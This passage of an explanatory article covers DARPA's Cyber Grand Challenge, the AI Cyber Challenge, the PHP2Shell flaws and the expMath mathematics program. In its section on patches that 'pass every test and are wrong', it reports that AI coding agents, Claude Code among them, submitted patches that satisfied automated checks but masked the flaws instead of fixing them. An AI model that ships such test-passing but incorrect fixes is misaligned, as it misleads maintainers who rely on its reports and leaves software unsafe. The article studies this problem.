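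Logic errors are a larger gap. The faulty translation of "tail" broke no memory rule when it printed lines instead of bytes. In an SQL injection attack, a website treats part of what a user typed as a database command, and every memory access is legal. Wallach is particularly concerned about parsers, the code that turns incoming data into something a program can use. Hand-written parsers in C and C++ are arguably behind 80% of recorded vulnerabilities. A safe language would remove many of those, but a program that uses a parser's output to decide whom to trust is still at risk if the output is wrong.

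Arithmetic can also go wrong in Rust. Rust stops the test version of a program if a sum is too large for its storage, but it normally doesn't stop the version that developers ship. An 8-bit number can go up to 255, so 250 + 10 wraps around to 4, and a program that checks whether the total is below 100 will let it through. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) found that some classes of C vulnerability remained after code was translated into Rust.

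Stopping the program can itself do damage. Wallach mentions a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Rust code assumed that a value was present and halted when it was missing. No attacker gained access, but the service went down.

A library translated from C to Rust needs some unsafe code if C programs are to keep using it, because they pass ordinary pointers that Rust cannot check. Good translators keep the amount small. In ORBIT's output, about one line in a thousand was unsafe. But a mistake in a single unsafe line can corrupt memory that the safe code depends on, so Rust's memory-safety guarantee holds only if the unsafe code in the program and in every library it uses is correct.

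The Morello processor checks each pointer, whichever language or keyword produced the instruction, so it can stop an out-of-bounds write in unsafe code that a safe language's compiler has let through. Machu and colleagues' tests on Morello included functions in Ada, a language common in aircraft that also lets programmers bypass its checks.

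## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

Safer processors and languages prevent memory errors only in software rebuilt or rewritten for them. Flaws in other software have to be found and fixed. DARPA (2016) cites estimates that a flaw lasted ten months on average before people found and fixed it, mostly by hand. The Cyber Grand Challenge tested whether computers could do this work in minutes without human help. It was the first hacking tournament in which only machines attacked and defended software.

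DARPA called the competing machines cyber reasoning systems. In the 2016 contest, each system received a compiled program it had never analyzed, without the source code. It searched for inputs that made the program misbehave and tried to turn them into proofs of vulnerability, which demonstrate a flaw by triggering it. It also produced a repaired version of the program and chose when to install it. These systems predated large language models and relied on conventional program analysis.

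### The qualifier and the final

The contest had a $55 million budget, according to Communications of the ACM. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event* reports that 104 teams registered in 2014 and 28 reached the qualifier in June 2015. Their systems had 24 hours to work on 131 programs, whereas human experts in a typical contest of this kind get about ten programs and 48 hours. The top seven teams received $750,000 each to prepare for the final.

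The final took place in a Las Vegas hotel on August 4, 2016, alongside the DEF CON hacking convention. The machines had no connection to the outside world. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records 96 rounds in just over nine hours. In nearly every round, each system had to defend its own copies of 15 small network services and could attack the other teams' copies.

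| System | Team | Score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure, a startup from Carnegie Mellon University | 270,042 | $2 million |
| Xandra | TECHx, from GrammaTech and the University of Virginia | 262,036 | $1 million |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish, from the University of California, Santa Barbara | 254,452 | $750,000 |
| Rubeus | DeepRed, from Raytheon | 251,759 | |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu, affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley | 247,534 | |
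| Jima | CSDS, from the University of Idaho | 246,437 | |
| Crspy | disekt, a team of four from Athens, Georgia | 236,248 | |

### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

The systems found flaws mainly by combining two techniques. The first, fuzzing, feeds a program a huge number of varied inputs and watches for crashes. A modern fuzzer takes an input that works, changes a few bytes, and records which parts of the program run. If the new input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) describes a contest fuzzer that could try about a million inputs an hour in a single process.

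Fuzzing rarely gets past conditions that few inputs satisfy. Suppose a program reads a 32-bit number *x* from a message and continues only if 3*x* + 5 = 3,000,002. A random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing this check, so the fuzzer may never test the code after it.

Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra. It follows a path through the program, collects the conditions an input must meet to take that path, and gives them to a solver. Here the solver quickly returns *x* = 999,999. The difficulty is the number of paths. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions in a row has 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion, and each further decision doubles the total.

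Fuzzing and symbolic execution compensate for each other's weaknesses. In Mechanical Phish, the fuzzer explored the program quickly, and symbolic execution followed only the paths that the fuzzer had marked as interesting. When a path passed a branch that no input had taken, the solver looked for an input that would take it, and the fuzzer continued from that input.

*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley 2018), by the head of ForAllSecure, credits fuzzing with 67% of the bugs Mayhem found and symbolic execution with 33%. But the fuzzer often found a bug only after symbolic execution had reached the right part of the program, so the percentages understate how much symbolic execution contributed.

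### An operating system with seven functions

All the contest programs ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system that DARPA derived from Linux. Programs could make only seven system calls: end the program, send data, receive data, wait for data, obtain memory, release memory, and get random numbers. DECREE had no files, threads or shared memory.

These restrictions made automation much easier. Symbolic execution has to calculate the effect of each operating system call, so its developers need a model of every call a program might make. DECREE needed only seven models, whereas Linux has hundreds of calls, many of which depend on files or other programs. Without threads, a program was also more likely to behave the same way each time it received the same input, so a change in behavior during fuzzing could usually be traced to a change in the input.

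In *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, Team Shellphish (2017) called DECREE "the biggest thing that made the CGC possible" with the technology of the time. The services were also small, and their developers had to write them in ordinary source code rather than processor instructions.

### How the scoring worked

A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so the organizers could not reward security alone. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain that they multiplied three measures because they wanted teams to do well at all of them. In each round of the final, a team's score for a service was

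100 × availability × security × evaluation.

- Availability ran from 0 to 1. It fell if the service failed the organizers' tests of its normal functions, or if a repair made it use over 5% more time or memory.
- Security was 2 if no opponent proved the service vulnerable in that round, and 1 if any did.
- Evaluation rewarded attacks. It was 1 plus the fraction of the six opponents that the team attacked successfully, so hitting three of them gave 1.5.

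The highest possible score was therefore 400. A proof of vulnerability counted if it either crashed the service in a controlled way, to represent running an attacker's code, or read four bytes of secret data, to represent theft.

Installing a patch took the service offline for one round, and its availability for that round was 0. The organizers designed this rule to imitate the cost of downtime in real businesses. During that round, opponents could download the patched program and look for remaining flaws.

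Suppose a service is in play for ten rounds and the team never successfully attacks it on other teams' machines. The table compares four outcomes, assuming the patches work.

| What happens | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| No patch and no successful attack | 10 × 200 | 2,000 |
| No patch, and attacks succeed in four rounds | 6 × 200 + 4 × 100 | 1,600 |
| Patch with no slowdown | 0 + 9 × 200 | 1,800 |
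| Patch that lowers availability to 0.8 | 0 + 9 × 160 | 1,440 |

Without a patch, the team loses 400 points to the attacks. It loses 200 with the fast patch and 560 with the slow one, so only the fast patch is worth installing. A patch that lowered availability below about 0.56 would lose the team more points than it saved, even if attacks would otherwise have succeeded in all ten rounds.

Mayhem might therefore hold back a working patch. Brumley explains that 5% overhead could make a patch not worth installing unless someone seemed to be attacking the service. The services were so small that one extra page of memory, the smallest block an operating system allocates, could reduce availability to zero.

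Under the formula, downtime loses all of a round's 200 points and a successful break-in loses half. That weighting may suit a service whose users mainly need it to stay online. An organization whose server holds cryptographic keys would probably rather shut it down for five minutes than let an attacker copy them.

### Why doing nothing would have come third

Shellphish expected attackers to succeed against about 70% of the services, based on the qualifier and practice rounds, so its system patched almost every service once, whether or not anyone had attacked it. In the final, competitors proved vulnerabilities in only 20 of the 82 services (24%). Shellphish estimates that it lost about 17,000 points in the rounds when its services were offline. It finished 15,590 points behind the winner.

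The team recalculated its result under other strategies. Without any patches, it would have scored 267,065 and come second. If it had patched each service only after launching its own attack, it would have scored 271,506 and won. These figures assume the other teams would have behaved the same way, but are consistent with the organizers' view that patching in response to attacks would have scored better.

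A system that connected and then did nothing would also have done well. In *The Only Winning Move*, fuzyll (2016) calculated from the released data that it would have scored 258,500, enough for third place and $750,000. Shellphish estimated 255,678, which would also have placed third. The real score might have been lower, because some attacks that failed against patched services could have worked against unpatched ones.

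Mayhem's result unintentionally showed the same thing. Mayhem won even though it made its last successful attack in round 49 and was offline for most of the second half. Its final score was only 4.5% above fuzyll's estimate of what an idle system would have scored, and less than half of the theoretical maximum of 568,800.

The ranking is therefore a poor guide to technical ability. Mechanical Phish proved 15 services vulnerable, more than any other system, and opponents successfully attacked fewer of its services than of any other system's. Luck with the performance measurements also affected scores. After Mechanical Phish patched one service in round 39, the measured performance of its other patched services dropped sharply. It withdrew all those patches, and its score fell from 2,792 points in that round to 1,048 in the next. Two other teams told Shellphish they had experienced similar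 interference.

According to fuzyll, the idle system scored well because the problem was hard and the machines were incomplete, not because the game was badly designed. That explains why so few attacks succeeded, but the rules also contributed to the high score. In the qualifier, an idle system scored zero because the organizers ran their own attacks on every service. They dropped these in the final, since attacks written for the original programs might not work once teams began changing them.

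### What the systems found and repaired

The qualifier provides the best evidence about repairs. The organizers knew of 590 flaws in its 131 programs, and the 28 teams together fixed all of them, though this does not show that any single system could. The teams found flaws in at least 99 of the programs, according to LegitBS's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). They could fix flaws they had not found because some repairs add general protections, such as checks that make many kinds of memory error harder to exploit.

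The organizers hoped teams would repair the specific flaws, and expected the limits on time and memory to discourage general protections. But they had also padded the small programs with an unnecessary document and a calculation on it, so that tiny changes would not distort the measurements. Teams removed the padding and used the time and memory this freed for general protections. Some of the replacement programs used fewer resources than the originals.

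The final produced no comparable count of repairs, because only competitors' attacks tested the patches. Price and colleagues found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that another team's patch had accidentally introduced. This is weak evidence that the patches were sound, because Shellphish avoided thoroughly analyzing its opponents' patched programs and knew of no team that did so. Those programs could contain code designed to crash or slow down its tools.

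The attacks covered a narrow range of flaws. *Re* (Stortz, 2017) quotes a mailing-list message in which the organizer Chris Eagle reported that most were stack overflows, which write past the end of a block of temporary data. Eagle thought only one successful attack legitimately exploited a more complex error in how a program manages longer-lived memory. In at least five of the 20 services, the machines found flaws that the services' authors had not planted.

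*Rise of the HaCRS*, a 2017 paper on adding human help to such systems, attributes the low number of successful attacks to the limits of the underlying techniques. Bugs in the prototypes also contributed. Mechanical Phish identified exploitable crashes in over 40 programs but produced only 15 working attacks. One misplaced line of code had disabled its attacks on services with several programs, and scheduling problems seem to have prevented others.

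### Mayhem against human teams

The organizers of DEF CON's own contest, which started the day after the final, invited Mayhem to play against 14 human teams. Mike Walker, who ran the program for DARPA, predicted that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

Mayhem finished last. LegitBS (2016), which ran the contest, gave it 72,047 points, compared with 113,555 for the winners and 73,368 for the team just above it. Mayhem was less than 2% behind that team, and Brumley reports that it was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. The human contest that year used programs and proofs of vulnerability in DARPA's format, so it was the kind of contest Mayhem's developers had built it for.

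Brumley made Mayhem and was also faculty mentor to the winning human team. That team once suspected a flaw in a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an attack in a fraction of a second because it could keep track of a complicated sequence of conditions. In Brumley's view, people were better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack, while Mayhem could find only the kinds of flaw its developers had programmed it to look for.

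### From DECREE to real software

The contest showed that a machine could find a flaw, prove it existed and repair the program without human help, at least for small programs on a very simple operating system. Walker compared the systems to the car that won DARPA's 2005 self-driving race but could not handle streets or traffic. In a Defense Department article on the event, he said that real bugs were more complex and that defending real networks would take a huge amount of additional engineering.

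Parts of the process already worked on ordinary software. In a separate study at Carnegie Mellon, Mayhem analyzed 37,391 Linux programs for about five minutes each and found 13,875 new bugs. About 250 of the resulting attacks would have let someone run commands on the computer. The study did not test whether Mayhem could repair the flaws and keep the programs working.

Goodman and Dinaburg describe the work needed to use another contest system, Cyberdyne, on zlib, a compression library used almost constantly across the internet. Engineers first adapted zlib to run on DECREE, which required its source code and a substitute for the standard C library. They also had to write small programs to call zlib's functions, because Cyberdyne could not determine automatically how developers would use them. The search was then automatic and found no memory errors. The engineers had expected this because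 people had already examined zlib closely. The search also never ran the code in one of the library's 15 main source files.

DARPA returned to fully automatic repair with the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, which used real open-source projects, as *SoK* (2026) describes.

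## The AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023 and ran it with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). As in 2016, teams had to build cyber reasoning systems that worked without human help. This time the systems received the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java, and their developers could use large language models. The systems no longer attacked each other. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report, notes that finalists had to publish their systems as open source.

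### The contest and its planted flaws

Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024, and DARPA (2024) awarded the top seven $2 million each to continue. The 2025 final ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, reports that the rules prohibited human interaction with the systems.

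*SoK* is the fullest account of the final. Members of the winning team led the study, but people from two other finalist teams and the organizers also contributed, and all seven teams could comment on drafts. The scored part of the final had 48 challenges based on 24 projects. The smallest project, a library that reads photo metadata, had 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, the network analyzer Wireshark, had 4.9 million.

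The organizers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of these by hand, modeling them on old flaws, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. In 16 of the 48 challenges, a system had to search a whole project. In the other 32, it received a recent code change and had to work out whether the change had introduced a flaw. Eight challenges had no planted flaw.

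### How the scoring worked

Points roughly reflected how much of a developer's time each kind of submission would save.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether a static analyzer's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle that links the submissions about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

A submission earned full points if it came immediately and half if it came at the deadline, so waiting could cut a patch from 6 points to 3. A system's total for each challenge also depended on its accuracy, the share *r* of its submissions that were correct. An accuracy of 90% barely reduced the total, while 50% reduced it by 6% and 40% by 13%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴.

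If a system immediately submitted one correct patch and one wrong one, its accuracy was 1/2 and it kept 15/16 of its 6 points, or about 5.6. If it submitted three wrong patches along with the correct one, its accuracy fell to 1/4 and it kept about 4.1 points. A system could therefore make a few wrong guesses and still keep most of its points, while a real maintainer would have had to read and reject each wrong patch.

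In the semifinal, a patch counted only if the same system had first demonstrated the flaw. This rule disadvantaged systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. In the final, the organizers instead tested each patch against all the teams' proofs of vulnerability.

### The results and the two sets of percentages

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). News reports from the time, such as one by CyberScoop, gave 77% and 61%. Those percentages match the slides that Carney, DARPA's program manager, presented at the awards, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, which counted 70 planted flaws. The organizers later corrected the count to 63, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives the corrected percentages, with an editor's note about the change.

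The corrected page still contains two slips. It refers to "63 challenges", although 63 is the number of flaws. It also says that teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but they patched 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 they identified.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
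| Real flaws announced | 1 | 18 |

The improvement is large, but the final also used different projects, larger budgets, a fairer rule for patches and newer language models. The totals combine the results of seven systems, so a software company can't use them to predict how any one system would perform.

The systems searched 54 million lines of code in the final and also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java, along with 11 patches, all for Java. Later counts are higher, and *SoK* lists 25 distinct real flaws and 12 patches. Many of the 25 only made a program run out of memory or stop with an error, so few of them resemble flaws that let an attacker take over a computer.

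DARPA also reported an average cost of $152 per task and compared it with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw. Carney defines a task as any successful submission, including a verdict on a static analyzer's warning. The teams spent $359,000 in all, enough for about 2,400 tasks at that average, and many of these must have concerned the same flaws. The teams patched 43 planted flaws, so they spent about $8,300 per patched flaw. That figure is too high for a single system, because seven systems were doing the same work, but it is a better comparison with what companies pay for the first report of a flaw.

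### Why Team Atlanta won

| Team | Score | Points for finding flaws | Points for patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | $39,800 |
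| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits received $3 million and Theori, a security company, $1.5 million. According to *SoK*, most of the gap in scores came from whether a system kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits stopped scoring after the third of seven phases and Theori after the fourth. The likely cause was Wireshark, whose compiled test programs take up about a terabyte of disk space.

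Other teams lost points because of ordinary bugs in their own systems. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug was second-best at finding flaws, but an error in how it submitted patches lost it most of its patch points. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. The winning system, from Team Atlanta, also failed silently on every challenge from one Java project. Team Atlanta has written that its members felt more relief than excitement when they heard the result, because a contest of this length demanded extreme reliability.

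Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions and finished 8.7 points behind, which gave Trail of Bits second place.

The researchers later ran simpler tools on the same 63 flaws under ideal conditions, to separate ability from reliability. Conventional fuzzing found 34 of the flaws. Two AI coding agents, given an input that triggered each flaw, correctly patched 31 and 33. The researchers conclude that a system that applied these basic techniques reliably throughout the contest would have finished in the top three. The ranking is therefore a poor measure of who had the best methods, as it was in 2016.

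### Language models and older tools

Every finalist still used fuzzing, and six of the seven had a language model read the code and write short programs that generated good starting inputs for the fuzzer. Five also had a model look for flaws in the code and try to demonstrate them. The model's failed attempts were useful too, because a fuzzer could start from an input that had almost worked.

Beyond that, the designs differed. Team Atlanta ran eight patching agents with different strategies and stopped when one produced a patch that passed its checks. Trail of Bits broke the work into fixed steps and used mid-priced models, while Theori gave its models as much freedom as possible. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest teams, used AI to write more than 90% of its system's code.

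Together, the teams found 22 planted flaws that conventional fuzzing had missed in the researchers' tests. Fifteen of these were in challenges that showed the system a recent change, a strong hint about where to look. Models also helped with Java, where fuzzing alone found only four of the 23 flaws, compared with 30 of 40 in C. Java programs often expect complicated file formats that fuzzing's random changes break, but a model can learn the format by reading the code.

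*SoK* credits most of the 22 finds to language models, since nearly every team had added them while few had improved their fuzzers in other ways. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by rerunning a system with one part removed at a time.

All of the systems failed on certain planted flaws. Triggering one of them required a chain of cryptographic calculations, and the models made small mistakes that added up. Several Java flaws made a program run forever instead of crashing, which left little information about where the problem was. Seven Java flaws went unpatched by every finalist and both of the researchers' coding agents.

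The contest also made the task easier than it would be in practice. Each scored project came with test programs that pass data to the code, and the organizers did not score five challenges that lacked them. A system for general use would have to write these programs itself and handle the different ways projects build their software.

False warnings were also hard to identify. The organizers sent out 13 warnings from static analyzers, five of them false. Systems that relied on demonstrating a flaw could confirm true warnings but not refute false ones. Systems that used a language model to judge the warnings could give an answer for each one, and the best of these got 10 of the 13 right.

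### Patches that pass every test and are wrong

A finalist's system typically tested a patch by rebuilding the program, rerunning the input that had caused the crash and then running the project's own tests. The researchers put the patches from their two coding agents through the same checks, and then two experts read them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced passing patches for 53 of the 63 flaws, but 20 of those patches (38%) were wrong. The other, much simpler agent produced 57 passing patches, of which 26 (46%) were wrong.

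The experts found errors such as these:

- An agent stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions instead of correcting the cause.
- An image library no longer crashed but calculated the wrong colors at the edges of a picture.
- A program that unpacks archives should only have checked whether links were safe, but the patch rewrote the links.
- A patch removed the line that released some memory, so the program leaked memory.

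The better finalists made fewer such mistakes. *SoK* reports that 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Shellphish, which fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, had no wrong patches, although it may simply have submitted fewer doubtful ones. Jeff Diecks of the Linux Foundation reports that in a larger review, researchers read 630 AI-written patches and found that 20 to 40% were wrong despite passing all automated checks.

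The list with slots 0 to 9 shows why tests miss these errors. Suppose the program doesn't check the slot number at all, a fuzzer crashes it with slot 5,000, and the project's own tests use only slots 0 to 4. Three possible patches would all pass:

| Patch | Crashing input and project tests | Proof that nothing outside the list changes | Proof that slots 0 to 9 store the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject slot 5,000 | Pass | Fails | Succeeds |
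| Reject every slot above 4 | Pass | Succeeds | Fails |
| Reject every slot above 9 | Pass | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Only the last patch is correct. More fuzzing would probably show that the first is incomplete, because slot 5,001 also crashes the program. It would not reveal the flaw in the second, which breaks half the list without causing a crash.

Requiring a proof that nothing outside the list changes would rule out the first patch but not the second. Some of the wrong patches the experts found could also meet a proof requirement and still be wrong. The cap on repetitions would meet a requirement that the program always finishes, and the patch that produced the wrong colors would meet a requirement for memory safety.

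Most projects have no full specification, so a person who knows the software still has to read the patch. The lack of a specification also limits what DARPA's count of 43 patched flaws shows. Testing each patch against every team's proofs of vulnerability was stricter than what any one team could do alone, but it still covered only a limited set of inputs.

### What happened to the real flaws

Before DARPA and its partners sent the systems' findings to the maintainers of the affected projects, the security company Ada Logics had to reproduce each flaw, because many maintainers already receive large numbers of poor bug reports. Woeste describes this process in *Hack to the Future*, written for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, the nonprofit that coordinated the work. Ada Logics confirmed all 27 candidate flaws it received.

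Maintainers did not always want reports of reproducible flaws. The documentation for Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, warns users to expect errors of any type when they process a file, so the project does not consider an input that causes an error to be a security problem. Some projects had already fixed their flaws before the reports arrived, probably because the contest teams had given them new test programs that found the same flaws. Automated testing had already found one of the reported flaws, but nobody had fixed it.

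Woeste concludes that the systems should check a project's documentation before they report anything. The fund asked maintainers about their experience, but Woeste doesn't quote any of their answers. The account therefore mainly shows how much human work it took to turn the systems' output into reports maintainers could use.

### The bonus round and the published systems

Four of the seven systems became public on the day of the results, and the others were due to follow within weeks. The systems were hard for outsiders to run because many depended on the contest's computing setup. Team Atlanta's researchers therefore built OSS-CRS, a framework that runs different systems on an ordinary computer or in the cloud and can combine their patches. The Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts it.

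DARPA and ARPA-H also offered the finalists $1.4 million for using their systems on important real software. A team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. When this round ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid $830,000.

The teams have continued since then:

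- The system from All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36.
- Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, including the web language PHP. Maintainers have fixed nine and confirmed eight more.
- The system from 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten in other software.

These results are better evidence that the systems are useful than the results on planted flaws, because people outside the contest accepted many of the reports. The results don't show how many flaws the systems missed, since nobody knows how many there were.

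Operators of power, water and health systems have been slower to adopt the tools. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some trusted their own security staff, and others were interested but could not get permission. The exception was a project by Trail of Bits and the US health department to look for flaws in medical devices. These devices often come without source code, so Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for them.

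### Finding flaws with AI in 2026

By 2026, general-purpose models could do much of what the finalists' specialized systems were built to do. Anthropic described one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, as too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at finding serious flaws. Nighswander said AI could now complete in hours a security review that used to take several people six months. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits argued that the contest systems were still much cheaper, since a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a commercial model and learn little. Nighswander and Brunson both work for companies that built contest systems, and Nighswander's company, Theori, sells its own.

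Finding flaws with AI reached a much wider public on October 21, 2026, when PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let attackers take over web servers. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that 70% of websites use PHP and that researchers found the flaws in audits using AI. The Hacker News credits the discovery to OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Calif. The flaws were in PHP itself, so even websites with no mistakes in their own code were at risk.

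The details leaked on October 20, two days before the researchers had planned to publish them. Many organizations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, took their websites offline until they could install the fixes. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, points out that these shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had broken in. By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of large-scale success. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

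### Attackers, defenders and the time to install a patch

DARPA expects AI tools to favor defenders. Developers can scan a change before they release it, when attackers have had little chance to exploit it. The contest systems were especially good at finding flaws in recent changes. A system that finds a flaw can also write the repair. OpenAI similarly said that advanced AI had found the flaws in PHP before attackers did.

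Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the same tools could give attackers an advantage. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and doesn't have to keep the program running properly, while a defender has to write a patch, make sure it is correct and install it on every affected computer. The contest's average of 45 minutes covers only writing the patch.

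The PHP case supports the worry about time. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) dates the first attempted attacks to October 17, three days before the leak and four days before the fixes. Large-scale attempts began shortly after the fixes came out, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Even if AI found the flaws first, some attackers were trying to use them before the public could install a fix.

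A small team of PHP maintainers had known about the bug for two years, according to Ferreira (2026) in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. Better tools for finding flaws do not help much when the people responsible lack the time to act on a report or do not recognize how serious it is. In the contest teams' later work, too, more flaws were found than fixed.

The evidence so far suggests that AI helps defenders most when they control their own code and can update it quickly, as a company running its own web service can. Owners of industrial and medical equipment are in a weaker position. Cybersecurity Dive notes that they often struggle to test patches on customized machines, if they can install patches at all, while an attacker with the same AI tools doesn't have to wait for them to finish.

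## DARPA's mathematics program and machine-checked proofs by AI

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a wrong patch could pass because the organizers had only a limited set of inputs to test it on. Mathematicians can hold AI to a stricter standard, because a proof assistant checks every step of a proof against an exact statement. In March 2025 DARPA invited proposals for Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath), a program that builds on such checking. AI companies overtook the program before its teams had published much. The companies' results are now the best evidence of how far people can rely on proofs from an author they have no reason to trust.

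### An AI co-author for mathematicians

According to its web page, DARPA's expMath program aims to develop an AI "co-author" that can propose and prove useful abstractions. One of the two parts of the work is decomposition, which means breaking a problem into lemmas, smaller statements that together prove the theorem.

Take the claim that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*. Since *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1), it is a product of three consecutive numbers. Two lemmas finish the proof:

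- Of any two consecutive whole numbers, one is even.
- Of any three consecutive whole numbers, one is divisible by 3.

The product is therefore divisible by both 2 and 3, and so by 6. Both lemmas are easy to prove once someone has thought of them, but in research, thinking of the right lemmas can take most of the effort.

The other part is translation between ordinary mathematical writing and a formal language such as Lean. Automatic translation into the formal language is called autoformalization. Experts need between a day and several weeks to translate a single page by hand, according to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*.

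DARPA's call for proposals, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), sets a single 36-month term with an evaluation every six months. It suggests that evaluators remove one or more lemmas from a research paper. The AI then has to supply each missing lemma or an equivalent one, formalize it, prove it and explain the proof in ordinary language. The target is to succeed on 90% of the problems in a hundredth of the time a graduate student would need. The tests should cover at least three fields, each illustrated with a famous problem: partial differential equations (the Navier–Stokes problem), number theory (the Riemann hypothesis) and computational complexity (P versus NP).

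DARPA selected 13 university-based teams in March 2026, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026). The UCLA team, which includes the mathematician Terence Tao, will work for three years on a project called ALPHA. The project aims to automate both parts of the work, using Lean and Isabelle to check the output. FirstIgnite's *UC Irvine & USC Secure $2.6M DARPA Grant for AI in Math* (2026) describes another three-year project, which will measure how much AI helps mathematicians with unsolved problems in the same three fields.

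DARPA's goal of a co-author is somewhat at odds with how it planned to measure progress. DARPA told applicants in its *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that evaluations would focus on fully automated systems and that it was not studying how people and AI work together. A system could therefore meet both numerical targets and still be a poor collaborator.

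By December 2026 the program had published little. *Lea* (2026), which expMath funded, presents an AI agent that translates mathematics into Lean under a mathematician's control. No scores from the six-monthly evaluations appear to be public, which is unsurprising given when the teams started.

### The gap that closed

DARPA justified the program in 2025 by citing "a wide gap" between the best AI and research in pure mathematics. In its call for proposals, it noted that most AI work aimed at competition problems for high-school students. Companies then closed much of the gap themselves. The table lists some of their results, all in Lean. The first four come from Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

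| Date | Result | Produced by | New mathematics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Prime number theorem, with human help when the AI got stuck | Math Inc. | No |
| March 2026 | Densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions | Math Inc. | No |
| September 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic | No |
| September 2026 | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow when an outside force acts | OpenAI | Yes |
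| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, with Claude | Yes |

Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took about 20 work-years and has some 500,000 lines. Anthropic's system wrote 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI proofs can be very wordy, so the line counts exaggerate the difference, but the difference in time is still enormous. Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalizing a more modern proof of the same theorem by hand, conceded defeat in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

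Progress on unsolved problems came just as quickly. In mid-2026, Scientific American reported that the best model in a test by leading mathematicians had got six or seven of ten research-level problems basically right, though the magazine still called such models deeply flawed assistants. Within months, companies had solved two of the three famous problems DARPA had used to illustrate its test fields.

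DARPA's premise about what AI could do was therefore out of date before the program's first year ended. The call for proposals also claimed that mathematics advances through better understanding, not just technical correctness. That claim has held up better, as the Riemann hypothesis shows.

### Seventeen million lines

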